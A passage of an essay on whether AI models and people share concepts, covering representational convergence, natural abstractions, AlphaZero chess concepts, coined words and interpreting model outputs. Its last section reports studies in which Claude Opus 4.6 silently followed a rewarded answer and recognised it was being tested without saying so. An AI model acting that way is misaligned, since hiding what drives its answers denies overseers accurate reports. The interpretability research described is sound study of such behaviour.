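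The road score, You and colleagues' measure of the whole collection, also adds less than it seems to, because it mostly repeats the local measure. The shortest set of roads connecting all the towns always includes the road from each town to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such roads made up about 88 per cent of those that image networks and language models shared.

Gröger and colleagues' correction can itself produce the loss of the trend. In one family of language models, it turned a rise in overall similarity with size (a correlation of 0.68) into a fall (−0.85), though these figures are rough because the family has only three sizes. But when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that whether models converge on the same overall arrangement remains an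 open question.

Even the trend in shared neighbours is less secure than it looked. Shi and colleagues found that, for the middle layers of one family of models, switching to another standard way of scaling the numbers changed the trend from 0.84 to −0.92. The studies give good evidence that image networks and language models share some broad groupings, but it is much less certain that they are becoming more alike as they improve, or that they would ever agree in detail.

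### Temperature and other useful summaries

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has a theory of why different minds should share concepts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few summaries, such as the temperature, are enough to predict what a thermometer on the far side of a sealed tank will show. The exact position of each molecule near you doesn't help, because collisions soon scramble it. The summaries are useful to almost anyone who wants to predict distant parts of the tank, whatever their reasons.

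Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many differently built minds will arrive at roughly the same ones. Wentworth ties "natural" to prediction, whereas Lewis called a property natural if the things that share it really are alike.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into a theorem. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the left and right sides of a tank of gas, but may use different hidden quantities to explain them. Alice uses temperature, which meets two conditions:

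- Once she knows the temperature, learning more about the left side tells her nothing more about the right side.
- She can work out the temperature from either side alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a quantity that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. They prove that if Bob's quantities fully explain the connection between the two sides, those quantities must determine the temperature. This is because the two sides have the same temperature, which is part of the connection that Bob's quantities have to explain.

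Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of the left side, or of the right side, as his explanation. So Alice can be sure of recovering her quantity from Bob's only if each side alone determines it. Both results hold approximately when a gas only roughly meets the conditions, as any real gas would.

The theorem guarantees that Bob has the information, but he may still lack the concept. If he stores the position and speed of every molecule on the left, someone could calculate the temperature from his records, but he might never do it and might have no way of grouping hot things together. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a mind with limited capacity would tend to keep the temperature, because it is the smallest summary that explains the connection. This is plausible and fits Griffiths's view that limits shape human minds, but Wentworth and Lorell don't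 prove it.

Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into the same parts, because the choice of parts affects which summaries are natural. Two stretches of one planet's orbit are part of the same ellipse. Orbits around different suns follow different ellipses but obey the same law of force. So the network that represented ellipses may also have learned a natural summary, though the law of force would help it more in a new solar system.

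Readers of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's proposal for experiments, objected that people develop very different concepts despite having the same kind of brain. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators sailing between two islands imagine a third and track its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this third island was an emergency refuge, and the navigators had great difficulty with Western maps. One reader distinguished the claim that useful summaries exist from the stronger claim that only one natural set of them exists.

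Wentworth replied that a tribe on a tropical island may never need the concept of snow. But Wentworth thinks natural summaries are separate from one another, so two people who both have a natural concept of snow can't have slightly different ones. This version of the hypothesis allows minds to have different sets of concepts, and it makes shared concepts depend on shared experience. Hu (2025) points out in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* that one dictionary line is enough to match the English and Chinese words for "horse", but people who had never come across a horse would need a long description.

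### Translation without a dictionary

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between networks without the kind of help Quine's linguist got from seeing the rabbit. They worked with text *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that summarise the meaning of a passage. Search engines, for example, can use them to find similar passages. Two networks can give the same passage completely different lists.

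Jha and colleagues took one network's lists for a million passages and a second network's lists for a million different passages. They trained a translator with three main goals: its translations should look like real lists from the second network, translating a list there and back should return the original, and passages that were similar before translation should stay similar afterwards. This is a little like aligning two unlabelled star charts by turning one until the constellations match.

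Jha and colleagues then tested the translator on batches of 8,192 new passages. For all twenty combinations of five networks, between 82 and 100 per cent of the translations were closer to the correct list than to any other. The pattern of similarities was usually enough to find the right translation, although Quine's argument suggests that many others might have met the three goals. Training was unstable, though, so they ran it several times and kept the best result.

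The translator succeeded partly because three of the five networks were built on BERT. Their lists were so alike that researchers could match at least 99 per cent of the passages between them without translation. For the other combinations, untranslated lists were useless, so the translator did find a real correspondence there. It did much worse on unfamiliar material such as hospital records, where its accuracy fell as low as 1 per cent between two networks from different families, while two of the BERT networks still matched perfectly.

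### Shared data and shared designs

The networks in these studies differ from one another much less than a machine differs from a brain. Most are transformers, and most learned from internet material. Even an image network trained without captions learns from photographs that people chose to take, which show dogs far more often than blank walls. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect networks trained on overlapping internet data to agree about broad categories. Huh and colleagues say that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that suit the available hardware. Networks could therefore converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

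Philosophical critics also question whether agreement between networks shows that they are converging on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks' representations align but finds no good reason to draw the Platonic conclusion. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that, without an account of what makes a representation about something, some of the alignment may be spurious correlation. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling test partly answers this objection by showing that the networks' agreement about neighbours is far above chance, but shuffling can't correct for a bias that all the networks share.

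Two networks may also produce the same output and still be organised very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports this difference between two groups of small networks that each draw a single picture. The first group came from a website where people repeatedly picked the images they liked and a program made small random changes to the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues trained the second group in the usual way to draw the same pictures.

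Kumar and colleagues call the representations in the trained networks *fractured* and *entangled*. A network that draws a face might use one mechanism for both eyes or a separate mechanism for each. If the mechanisms are separate, its representation of eyes is fractured. The representation is also entangled if changing one eye distorts the chin. You couldn't tell from the finished face whether the representation was fractured or entangled. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point about causes, that two representations can match on everything observed but differ on what an intervention would do.

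Huh and colleagues could reply that a network that draws only one picture has little need for a general concept of an eye, and that they expect convergence only in systems with many tasks. This is a fair reply, but Kumar and colleagues doubt that large models escape the problem. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take similar systems to be different. The clock and pizza networks seemed to add by different methods until researchers found the same disc in both.

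### Would people agree?

Even if every large network agreed about which things are alike, this would not show that people agree with them. In the experiment with altered pictures of dogs, for example, the two networks both recognised cats by a pattern that people can't see.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats similarity to human brain activity as a separate test. If better models come closer to a true representation of the world, and brains have such a representation too, then better models should also be more like brains. There is already some reason to doubt this, because among the image networks that researchers compared with human similarity judgements, larger ones matched people no better than smaller ones did. If larger networks do become more like one another, as Huh and colleagues expect, they can apparently do so without becoming more like people.

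Agreement between people and networks would be easier to interpret if the networks had not learned from human material. Researchers could train one system on radar and another on sound, with no captions or human-chosen photographs, and then compare which objects each system represents as most similar with which ones volunteers judge most similar. If the results from both systems and the volunteers matched, it would be hard to explain the match by copying. If the two systems matched only each other, researchers would have to find out which features both had detected.

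## Could a model hold a concept that people cannot understand?

Two systems that matched only each other might share a concept that people lack. The AI researcher Been Kim pictures the concepts people have and the concepts machines have as two overlapping circles. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) uses this picture to explain why people and AI systems misunderstand each other. The idea of a safe king belongs in the overlap, because both chess players and chess programs have something like it. A possible machine-only concept comes from the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised the experts, and if there was a general idea behind it, nobody has yet worked out what it was.

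Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts in the overlap would differ if we looked closely. But many concepts that two people share would differ too. You and your neighbour may disagree about whether a bar stool is a chair and still have no trouble talking about chairs. The picture is useful only if we count a concept as shared when the match is close enough for the purpose.

### Unfamiliar, hard to learn or impossible to learn

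Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term *alien concepts* for a small subset of machine-only concepts. The model must use the concept in its computation, and people must be unable to translate it into their own terms even with effort and good explanations. Many other machine-only concepts may just be unfamiliar, as *goluboy* (Russian for light blue) is to an English speaker who has never studied Russian.

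Some concepts are hard to learn in one way and easy in another. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an experiment in which Stephen Muggleton and colleagues showed people examples of a concept that depended on how things were related. People could not reliably work it out from the examples, but they could apply it to new cases when given a definition that a program had learned in explicit symbols. If the researchers had stopped after the examples, they might have concluded that the concept was beyond human understanding.

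It is less clear what would make a concept impossible to learn. Suppose a machine groups ten billion molecules in a way that follows no pattern, so that the only definition of the group is the full list. Nobody could memorise the list, but a chemist with a computer could check whether any given molecule was on it. Whether she has the concept depends on whether we let her use the computer. It would be much stranger if a concept were short and simple for a machine but beyond every person, however long they studied it and whatever tools they had.

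*Explanatory Optimism* is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's name for the hope that this doesn't happen. Its strong form is that people can understand everything that matters for another intelligence's behaviour, as long as both belong to the same "explanatory complexity class". Its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people plenty of time, memory aids and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present this as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true. They also don't define the complexity classes, which makes the conjecture hard to test.

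They compare it to the fact that any universal computer can simulate any other. But simulating something isn't the same as understanding it. With enough paper and time, you could carry out every multiplication in a language model by hand and still have no idea why it gave its answer.

### Contents that people lack

Cappelen and Dever approach the question through *content*, which is what a word, picture or signal means. They imagine that people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. A data-mining system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports, traffic records and other data, and identifies one crucial factor. It lists some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure as instances. The factor could be a known disease, or a new one that only needs a name. But it could also cut across our categories of disease, weather and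 violence, so we would hardly know what kind of thing to look for.

Even then, we would know that the system was dividing things into those that have the factor and those that don't. We might learn to do the same from enough examples. Cappelen and Dever's other case takes away this advantage. A map-making system is free to redesign its own maps, and it gradually adopts projections that people find unnatural, mixes distances with dates and political ties, and uses symbols that mean something only in relation to all the others. In the end, people might not recognise the result as a map at all. (Davidson would ask why we should still call it meaningful. One answer is that other machines might use it to find their way.)

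Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to deal with content we can't translate. One is *bridging*, finding something in our own language that is close enough. A description of a painting leaves out a great deal, but you can still learn from it who is in the picture. "I am in pain" doesn't mean the same as "ouch", since only the first is a statement, but a listener who treats them as equivalent will still understand well enough. With a bridge to the strange map, we might learn only which towns are easy to travel between.

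The other way is *integration*, in which we adopt the machine's concept as our own. The obvious method is deference, which is easy but adds very little to our understanding. We could introduce the word "gloobish" and stipulate that it means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". But we could also stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek, and we would understand no more Greek than before.

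Cappelen and Dever want a deeper kind of deference, in which "gloobish" comes to mean the feature itself and the red light is no longer part of the meaning. People already defer to one another in this way. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" meant elms, because he left it to others to say which trees were elms. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that this would work with a machine. Deferring to someone may require thinking that they know more than you do, and perhaps an AI system doesn't know anything. Human deference may also be the wrong way to acquire a meaning that didn't come from a human community.

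Even if it works, people may learn the word long before they grasp the concept. Someone who can't recognise an elm can't apply "elm" to a new tree without help. But doctors who had the word "gloobish" and the machine could test whether gloobish patients recover when they move away, or whether gloobish birds avoid certain lakes. As they learned what follows from being gloobish, they would grasp more of the concept, even if they still needed the red light to detect gloobishness.

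### Meanings fixed in a different way

According to Cappelen and Dever, the facts that give an AI system's words their meaning might be alien as well. On one well-known theory, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers, each learning the name from an earlier one, leads back to him. This depends on how people happen to use names, and a different kind of speaker might use them differently. Cappelen and Dever suggest that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, collected and stored the text GPT-3 trained on. This particular suggestion isn't very convincing, because the archive could influence the model only through the text, and people wrote most of that text to talk about things like snow.

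There has to be some limit on which facts can fix a meaning. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who insists that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs, intentions or conventions, Alex replies that rocks mean things in their own way, through the position of their quartz crystals. To rule this out, they ask what content is for. They compare this to asking whether people who barter and have no banks could have a recession. A recession is a slowdown in economic activity, so a collapse in bartering could count as one, but everyone needing a haircut could not. Similarly, a machine's signals have content only if treating them as meaningful helps to explain something, such as how the machine guides its actions or how well it does its job. The data-mining system could pass this test, unlike the rock.

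### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect concepts beyond human description. At any moment, a network's internal state is a list of numbers. A *property* of these states is any way of dividing them into those that have it and those that lack it. The argument then compares the number of properties with the number of descriptions:

1. Every description, in words, mathematics or code, is a finite string of symbols. We can list all such strings by starting with the shortest and putting strings of equal length in alphabetical order. So we can number the descriptions 1, 2, 3 and so on.
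2. If the numbers in a state can vary continuously, there are infinitely many states. Georg Cantor proved that nobody can list all the properties of infinitely many states. Suppose someone claims to have such a list. Pick out an endless series of states and define a new property, which the first state has only if it lacks the first property on the list, the second state has only if it lacks the second property, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list, so the list was incomplete.
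3. There are therefore properties that no finite description picks out.

The mathematics is correct, but as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, a real network stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has only finitely many states. Three units that are each either on or off have eight states, and there are 256 ways to divide them, as with the mushrooms. A list of 4,096 numbers with 16 binary digits each has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states and vastly more properties. In principle, we could describe each property by listing the states that have it, but most of these descriptions would be far too long to be useful.

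Pierucci and colleagues also grant that most properties represent nothing, because the network never uses them. This seems to me the more serious problem. A real network's program and weights are finite, and together they determine how it treats every state, so any distinction it uses has a finite description. Cantor's argument does prove that indescribable properties exist, but no real network could use them.

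The same count applies to human brains, if we treat the activity of nerve cells as continuous, and even to a mercury thermometer, since the mercury can stand at infinitely many heights. A thermometer has no concepts, so the count alone doesn't show that a model has concepts people can't understand.

A finite description doesn't guarantee understanding. The printed weights of a large network would fill millions of pages, and nobody would learn much from reading them. The question is whether a network uses distinctions that have no *short* description in terms people can grasp, and we can't answer it by counting properties.

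### Searching with human labels

Pierucci and colleagues make a better argument, which is that researchers have mostly looked for concepts people already have. Interpretability studies have found representations of sentiment, truth, refusal, places, grammar and other familiar things, but most of their methods start from a human label. To train a probe for sentiment, for example, researchers need texts that people have already marked as positive or negative. Some methods don't need labels, but researchers still tend to judge the results by whether people can name them. A search like this would find mostly human concepts even if the network contained many others. Pierucci and colleagues compare the situation to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why we have seen no sign of aliens in such a large universe.

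AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network. This is better evidence of agreement than a language model could provide, because AlphaZero can't have picked up the concepts from human writing, although people did give it the board and the rules. But these probes, like the ones that looked for objects in DINOv2, start from human labels, so they would miss any concept that people lack. The study also used a method that didn't start from labels. It too found several patterns that people could interpret, so the familiar results don't come entirely from the labels.

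Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers can search for a concept without knowing what it is, because identifying a representation and interpreting it are separate tasks. Researchers can find out where a pattern of activity occurs, what triggers it and what happens when they strengthen or remove it before they can say what it means. Science has often worked in this order. Wilhelm Röntgen named the rays he discovered in 1895 "X-rays" because he didn't know what they were. Doctors were soon using them to look at broken bones, but physicists didn't establish that they were waves like light until 1912.

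Pierucci and colleagues imagine a model with a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. A person might say that all of these upset an expectation. The feature might be responding to a more exact similarity that "upset expectation" only approximates.

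The model might also be using no single similarity. Networks can store several unrelated features in overlapping patterns, so a feature that seems to have a mysterious meaning may be two or three ordinary ones mixed together. Similarly, if one switch in an old house turns on both the porch light and the kitchen radio, the electrician needs to separate the wires, not find a new concept that covers lights and radios.

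### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

In the best experiment so far, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that only a machine had and then tried to teach them to people (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). They started from chess positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, chose different moves. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it chooses a move, so the researchers could compare its internal activity along the continuation it rated highest with its activity along worse ones. They then looked for a simple combination of as few internal numbers as possible that stayed higher along the best continuation, or lower for plans that avoid something. They treated each such combination as a possible concept.

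To find the useful candidates, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each one to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They showed it positions that illustrated the candidate, then tested it on new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For those that passed, the weaker version learned much more from the positions that illustrated them than from random ones. The researchers then kept only candidates that they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

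The pupils in the final experiment were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, and each grandmaster had a different set of concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

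| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters' score rose from 25 to 47 per cent, with answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's choice. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One of the puzzles illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to attack, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still be better off. If the pawn had stayed where it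 was, the same sacrifice would lose. On this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four.

Chess players already knew every part of this plan, including how to provoke a weakness and when to sacrifice a queen. But the combination surprised the grandmaster, who called it "not natural". *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that people lack such knowledge but can grasp it. In the terms used earlier, this is a difference of repertoire.

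The evidence for learning is suggestive, but the experiment was very small. The second set of puzzles may have been easier for some concepts. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to consider odd-looking moves, although Schut and colleagues point out that players at this level already do so. A comparison group who studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions would have helped. The researchers made that comparison for the weaker version of AlphaZero but not for people.

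The method also couldn't have found a concept that nobody can learn, because the researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another program. This filter didn't test whether people could learn them, but it still favoured concepts that can be learned from a few examples. Schut and colleagues also admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common, so a grandmaster may learn to use a concept that neither the grandmaster nor the researchers can put into words.

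### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think that people will need new words to talk about such concepts. A long description in existing words may be possible for any concept, they argue, but it would be hard to use, just as it would be hard to discuss building regulations without the word "house". This is their reply to the objection that existing language must be enough because we can't understand what we can't describe. They also think a new word would guard against a common mistake. Researchers who find a unit that responds to positive reviews and call it the "sentiment" unit may assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment, whereas a new name would remind them to check whether it does.

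To create a new word, researchers add a token to a model's vocabulary and use it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". They then train only the numbers that represent the new token, until the model responds in the desired way.

In a first trial, researchers created a new word for what Gemma, a small Google model, grades as a good answer. Gemma graded its own answers out of five, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-graded ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma's grades averaged 3.8. When they asked for answers that were "not good", the average was 3.2. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a four, but one response gave a clue to how it grades. When asked for a "not good" answer, Gemma refused to provide a recipe for tiramisu, and refusals were often among its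 lowest-graded answers.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on seven simple concepts, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, the new words moved a later version of Gemma 92 per cent of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. The researchers then asked the model what the words meant. It described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", though its training had included no descriptions of the new words. To check the model's descriptions, the researchers replaced each new word in the request with a summary of them. The summaries worked almost as well, moving the model 83 per cent of the way.

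When Hewitt and colleagues asked the model for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". They tried asking for "a lack answer", and the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. They call such words *machine-only synonyms*. But the concept is brevity, which people chose and understand. Only the choice of word is strange, and a person might guess that a "lack answer" should be short.

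Another of their words comes closer to naming a machine's concept. It stands for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when given the new word, but only 28 per cent when given five examples instead. People can define this concept in one sentence, but most of us would struggle to tell which of two answers Gemini would assign the higher probability. So it is possible to state a concept without being able to apply it, which is the reverse of the grandmasters' situation.

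### What would count as finding one

Pierucci and colleagues propose three signs of a representation that people can't interpret. Researchers can find it reliably in many contexts, changing it has specific effects on what the model does, and every attempt to say what it means gives a poor or unstable answer. They recommend testing the effects on new data and comparing them with the effects of random changes of the same size.

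These signs would identify only a candidate for an alien concept in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. Researchers would also have to rule out that it is a mixture of ordinary features, and then try seriously to teach it to people with examples, definitions, new words and instruments. Even if they failed, a better teacher might succeed later, as Muggleton's experiment suggests. It is therefore much harder to show that a concept is alien than to show that it isn't, which only requires teaching it to someone. The strongest evidence we could reasonably expect is that other models pick up the concept quickly while capable people still can't use it after long practice.

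Nobody has reported a concept that people cannot understand. Pierucci and colleagues give hypothetical examples, as do Cappelen and Dever. As far as number theorists can tell, the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Lean checked in November 2026 uses human concepts. The closest real case may be the invisible patterns that image networks use to recognise cats. People can't see ultraviolet light either, but they understand it well enough with the help of instruments. It is still unclear whether people could understand the cat patterns in the same way, because nobody has fully described them.

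Bad luck could easily explain why the grandmasters didn't improve on five of the chess concepts, since they were given only four puzzles before the lesson and about four after it. It would be more interesting if a larger group of strong players couldn't learn the same concepts after months of lessons, while a weaker version of AlphaZero could still learn them from a few examples.

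## How far can an AI system's words be taken at face value?

An ordinary word may mislead people more than a concept they lack and have no familiar name for, because people who hear the word assume they know which concept it expresses. Two speakers can attach different concepts to one word and still agree almost every time they use it, as long as they rarely discuss the cases where the concepts differ.

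### Agreement on 97 files in 100

In this invented example, a lender uses a model that marks some loan applications "high risk", by which the lender means the applicant is likely to miss payments. Experienced staff check 10,000 files and agree with the model about 9,700 of them. The applicants include 400 seasonal workers, such as fishermen, who earn most of their money in a few months of the year.

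| Applicants | Files | Disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers | 400 | 240 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 9,600 | 60 | 99.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 97% |

In all 240 disagreements about seasonal workers, the model's verdict was "high risk" and the staff's was not. The average barely reflects this because the group is so small. Even if the model had disagreed with the staff about all 400 seasonal workers and nobody else, overall agreement would have been 96 per cent. A manager who checked 100 files at random would find about three disagreements and probably assume they were ordinary mistakes. But if the lender opened a branch in a fishing town where half the applicants were seasonal workers, agreement there would be only about 70 per cent.

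Perhaps the model's "high risk" means "income varies a lot from month to month". Among people with salaries, a sudden drop in income often comes before missed payments, so this concept and the lender's pick out nearly the same applicants, but that isn't true among fishermen. Or the model may have the lender's concept and misjudge fishermen. The 10,000 verdicts can't show which explanation is right, but new cases could. Suppose the lender adds to a fisherman's file that he has repaid ten loans on time. A model that estimates missed payments should now give him a lower risk, while one that tracks uneven income should not.

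### Radical interpretation of a machine

Davidson used the term *radical interpretation* for working out from scratch what a speaker believes and means. His interpreter has only the speaker's behaviour to go on. In David Lewis's version, the interpreter is given all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to find out what he believes, wants and means. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) explains how radical interpretation might apply to machines. An interpreter of an AI system can start from the computational facts, such as the network's weights, activity, inputs and outputs, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. Nobody has such complete information about a human brain.

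The interpreter has to work out beliefs, goals and meanings together, because each affects what the others explain. Suppose someone asks an AI agent for the cheapest train ticket, and it buys one for £40 when another costs £35. The agent may have recorded the £35 ticket as sold out, it may treat "cheapest" as "cheapest refundable", or it may take the first acceptable ticket in the list. The purchase fits all three explanations. If the interpreter shuffles the list and the agent still buys the £40 ticket, it isn't just taking the first one. If it switches to the £35 ticket once that becomes refundable, it probably treats "cheapest" as "cheapest refundable".

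The method relies on the principle that a system with a goal tends to do what would achieve the goal if its beliefs were true. Chalmers expects this principle to hold even for minds very unlike ours. The method doesn't require the system to work like a brain, and it uses far more evidence than a definition or a single answer provides.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that some distinctions, such as that between believing a statement and accepting it, show up only in behaviour across many situations. A barrister may accept during a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across situations, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. To tell which of the two a model is doing, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately. A probe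 that finds a pattern for "true" in the model's activity can't tell them apart. The pattern may not even represent truth, because "widely believed by experts" would fit most of the same examples.

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that too many artificial systems would have minds if being interpretable in this way were enough. Chalmers avoids the objection by using a weaker notion. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has the goal of changing it, whether or not it has a mind. The lender only needs to know what the model tracks and what it will do.

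### Reading human meanings in

An interpreter can also read her own human concepts into an AI system's words. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use the term *linguistic pareidolia* for seeing a human-like mind in fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. They claim that such an impression can be much stronger than the evidence for it, not that it is always wrong.

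The principle of charity adds to the danger. An interpreter who assumes that the credit model is mostly right will translate its "high risk" as the lender's "high risk" and count the 300 disagreements as errors. "Uneven income" might fit all 10,000 verdicts, but she can't choose that translation if it never occurs to her. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson also held that an interpreter must apply standards of coherence and rationality to attribute beliefs correctly. But some language models give contradictory answers when the order of the questions changes, so an interpreter who finds a coherent set of beliefs may have imposed that coherence herself.

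McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, rejects the principle of charity and would attribute beliefs and meanings only after working out what the speaker perceives. For the credit model, this would mean first finding out which facts in a file change its verdict, and an interpreter would discover fairly soon that monthly income is one of them.

### Does public language settle the meaning?

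On an opposing view, a model that says "high risk" means high risk whatever happens inside it, because the public language fixes what words mean. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient has misunderstood the word. Burge argued that the patient's belief is still about arthritis, though false, which fits the way he accepts the doctor's correction. Chalmers thinks language models arguably inherit the meanings of their words from the people who wrote their training text.

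*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words have meaning only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions, that language models lack these intentions, and that deference to human speakers can't take their place. It still grants that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what a model writes.

This dispute matters less to the lender than it may seem, because either way it turns away people who would have repaid. The model's 240 verdicts about fishermen are false if public language fixes their meaning, but they may be true statements about something else if it doesn't. Chalmers distinguishes *wide content*, which depends on a thinker's surroundings, from *narrow content*, which depends only on its internal states. In Putnam's example, the lakes on a distant planet contain a different clear liquid, so its inhabitants' word "water" refers to that liquid even if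 their brains are in the same states as ours. The wide content of a model's words may determine whether its statements are true, but their narrow content is probably a better guide to what the model will do next.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who look inside a model usually ask what sets off a pattern of activity and what the pattern causes. Chalmers connects the first question with theories on which a state's meaning depends on the information it carries, and the second with theories on which it depends on how the system uses the state. Most philosophers doubt that either kind of theory is enough on its own. A pattern that responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge may look like a concept of that bridge until researchers find that other bridges also set it off.

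In another experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers found activity that helped a language model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and edited the model so that it answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as if it had acquired a new belief. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

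Researchers' categories can also determine what they find with a probe. Friedman and Duede give the example of networks trained on Othello, where the results depended heavily on how researchers classified the discs. The networks' activity fitted the labels "mine" and "yours" much better than the more obvious "black" and "white".

### Turning activity into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of networks to translate a language model's internal states into English and back. Both networks start as copies of the model. The first turns an internal state, which is a list of numbers, into a description. The second is trained to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what a given state encodes,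 so researchers can't directly mark a description right or wrong. Training instead rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt numbers more accurate.

The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where always guessing the average state would score 0 and a perfect system would score 1. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the English words have their usual meanings, because the two networks could develop a private code. In some early trials, the text became garbled while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both networks on ordinary summaries written by Claude. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. None of these changes lowered the score much, so the second network seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions.

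A further experiment tested whether the descriptions match something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its internal states did. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions, rebuilt the states from the old and new versions, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't specify which number to give, so the word "rewarded" apparently described something that worked as a reward in the model. This is a single case, and the result is rather fragile, since small changes to the instructions also changed the model's answers.

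The descriptions can also contain things that the model leaves out of its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined sixteen tests of Claude Opus 4.6. On ten of them, descriptions in more than 5 per cent of the transcripts indicated that the model had recognised it was being tested, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote this in its answers. But on a test about blackmail, the descriptions indicated this recognition less often than the model's own words did. The researchers had sampled only fifty tokens from each long response, and even descriptions of tokens right next to a remark about being tested did not mention it.

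The descriptions often get details wrong. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme or recurred at several nearby tokens. Readers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model was planning in the same way.

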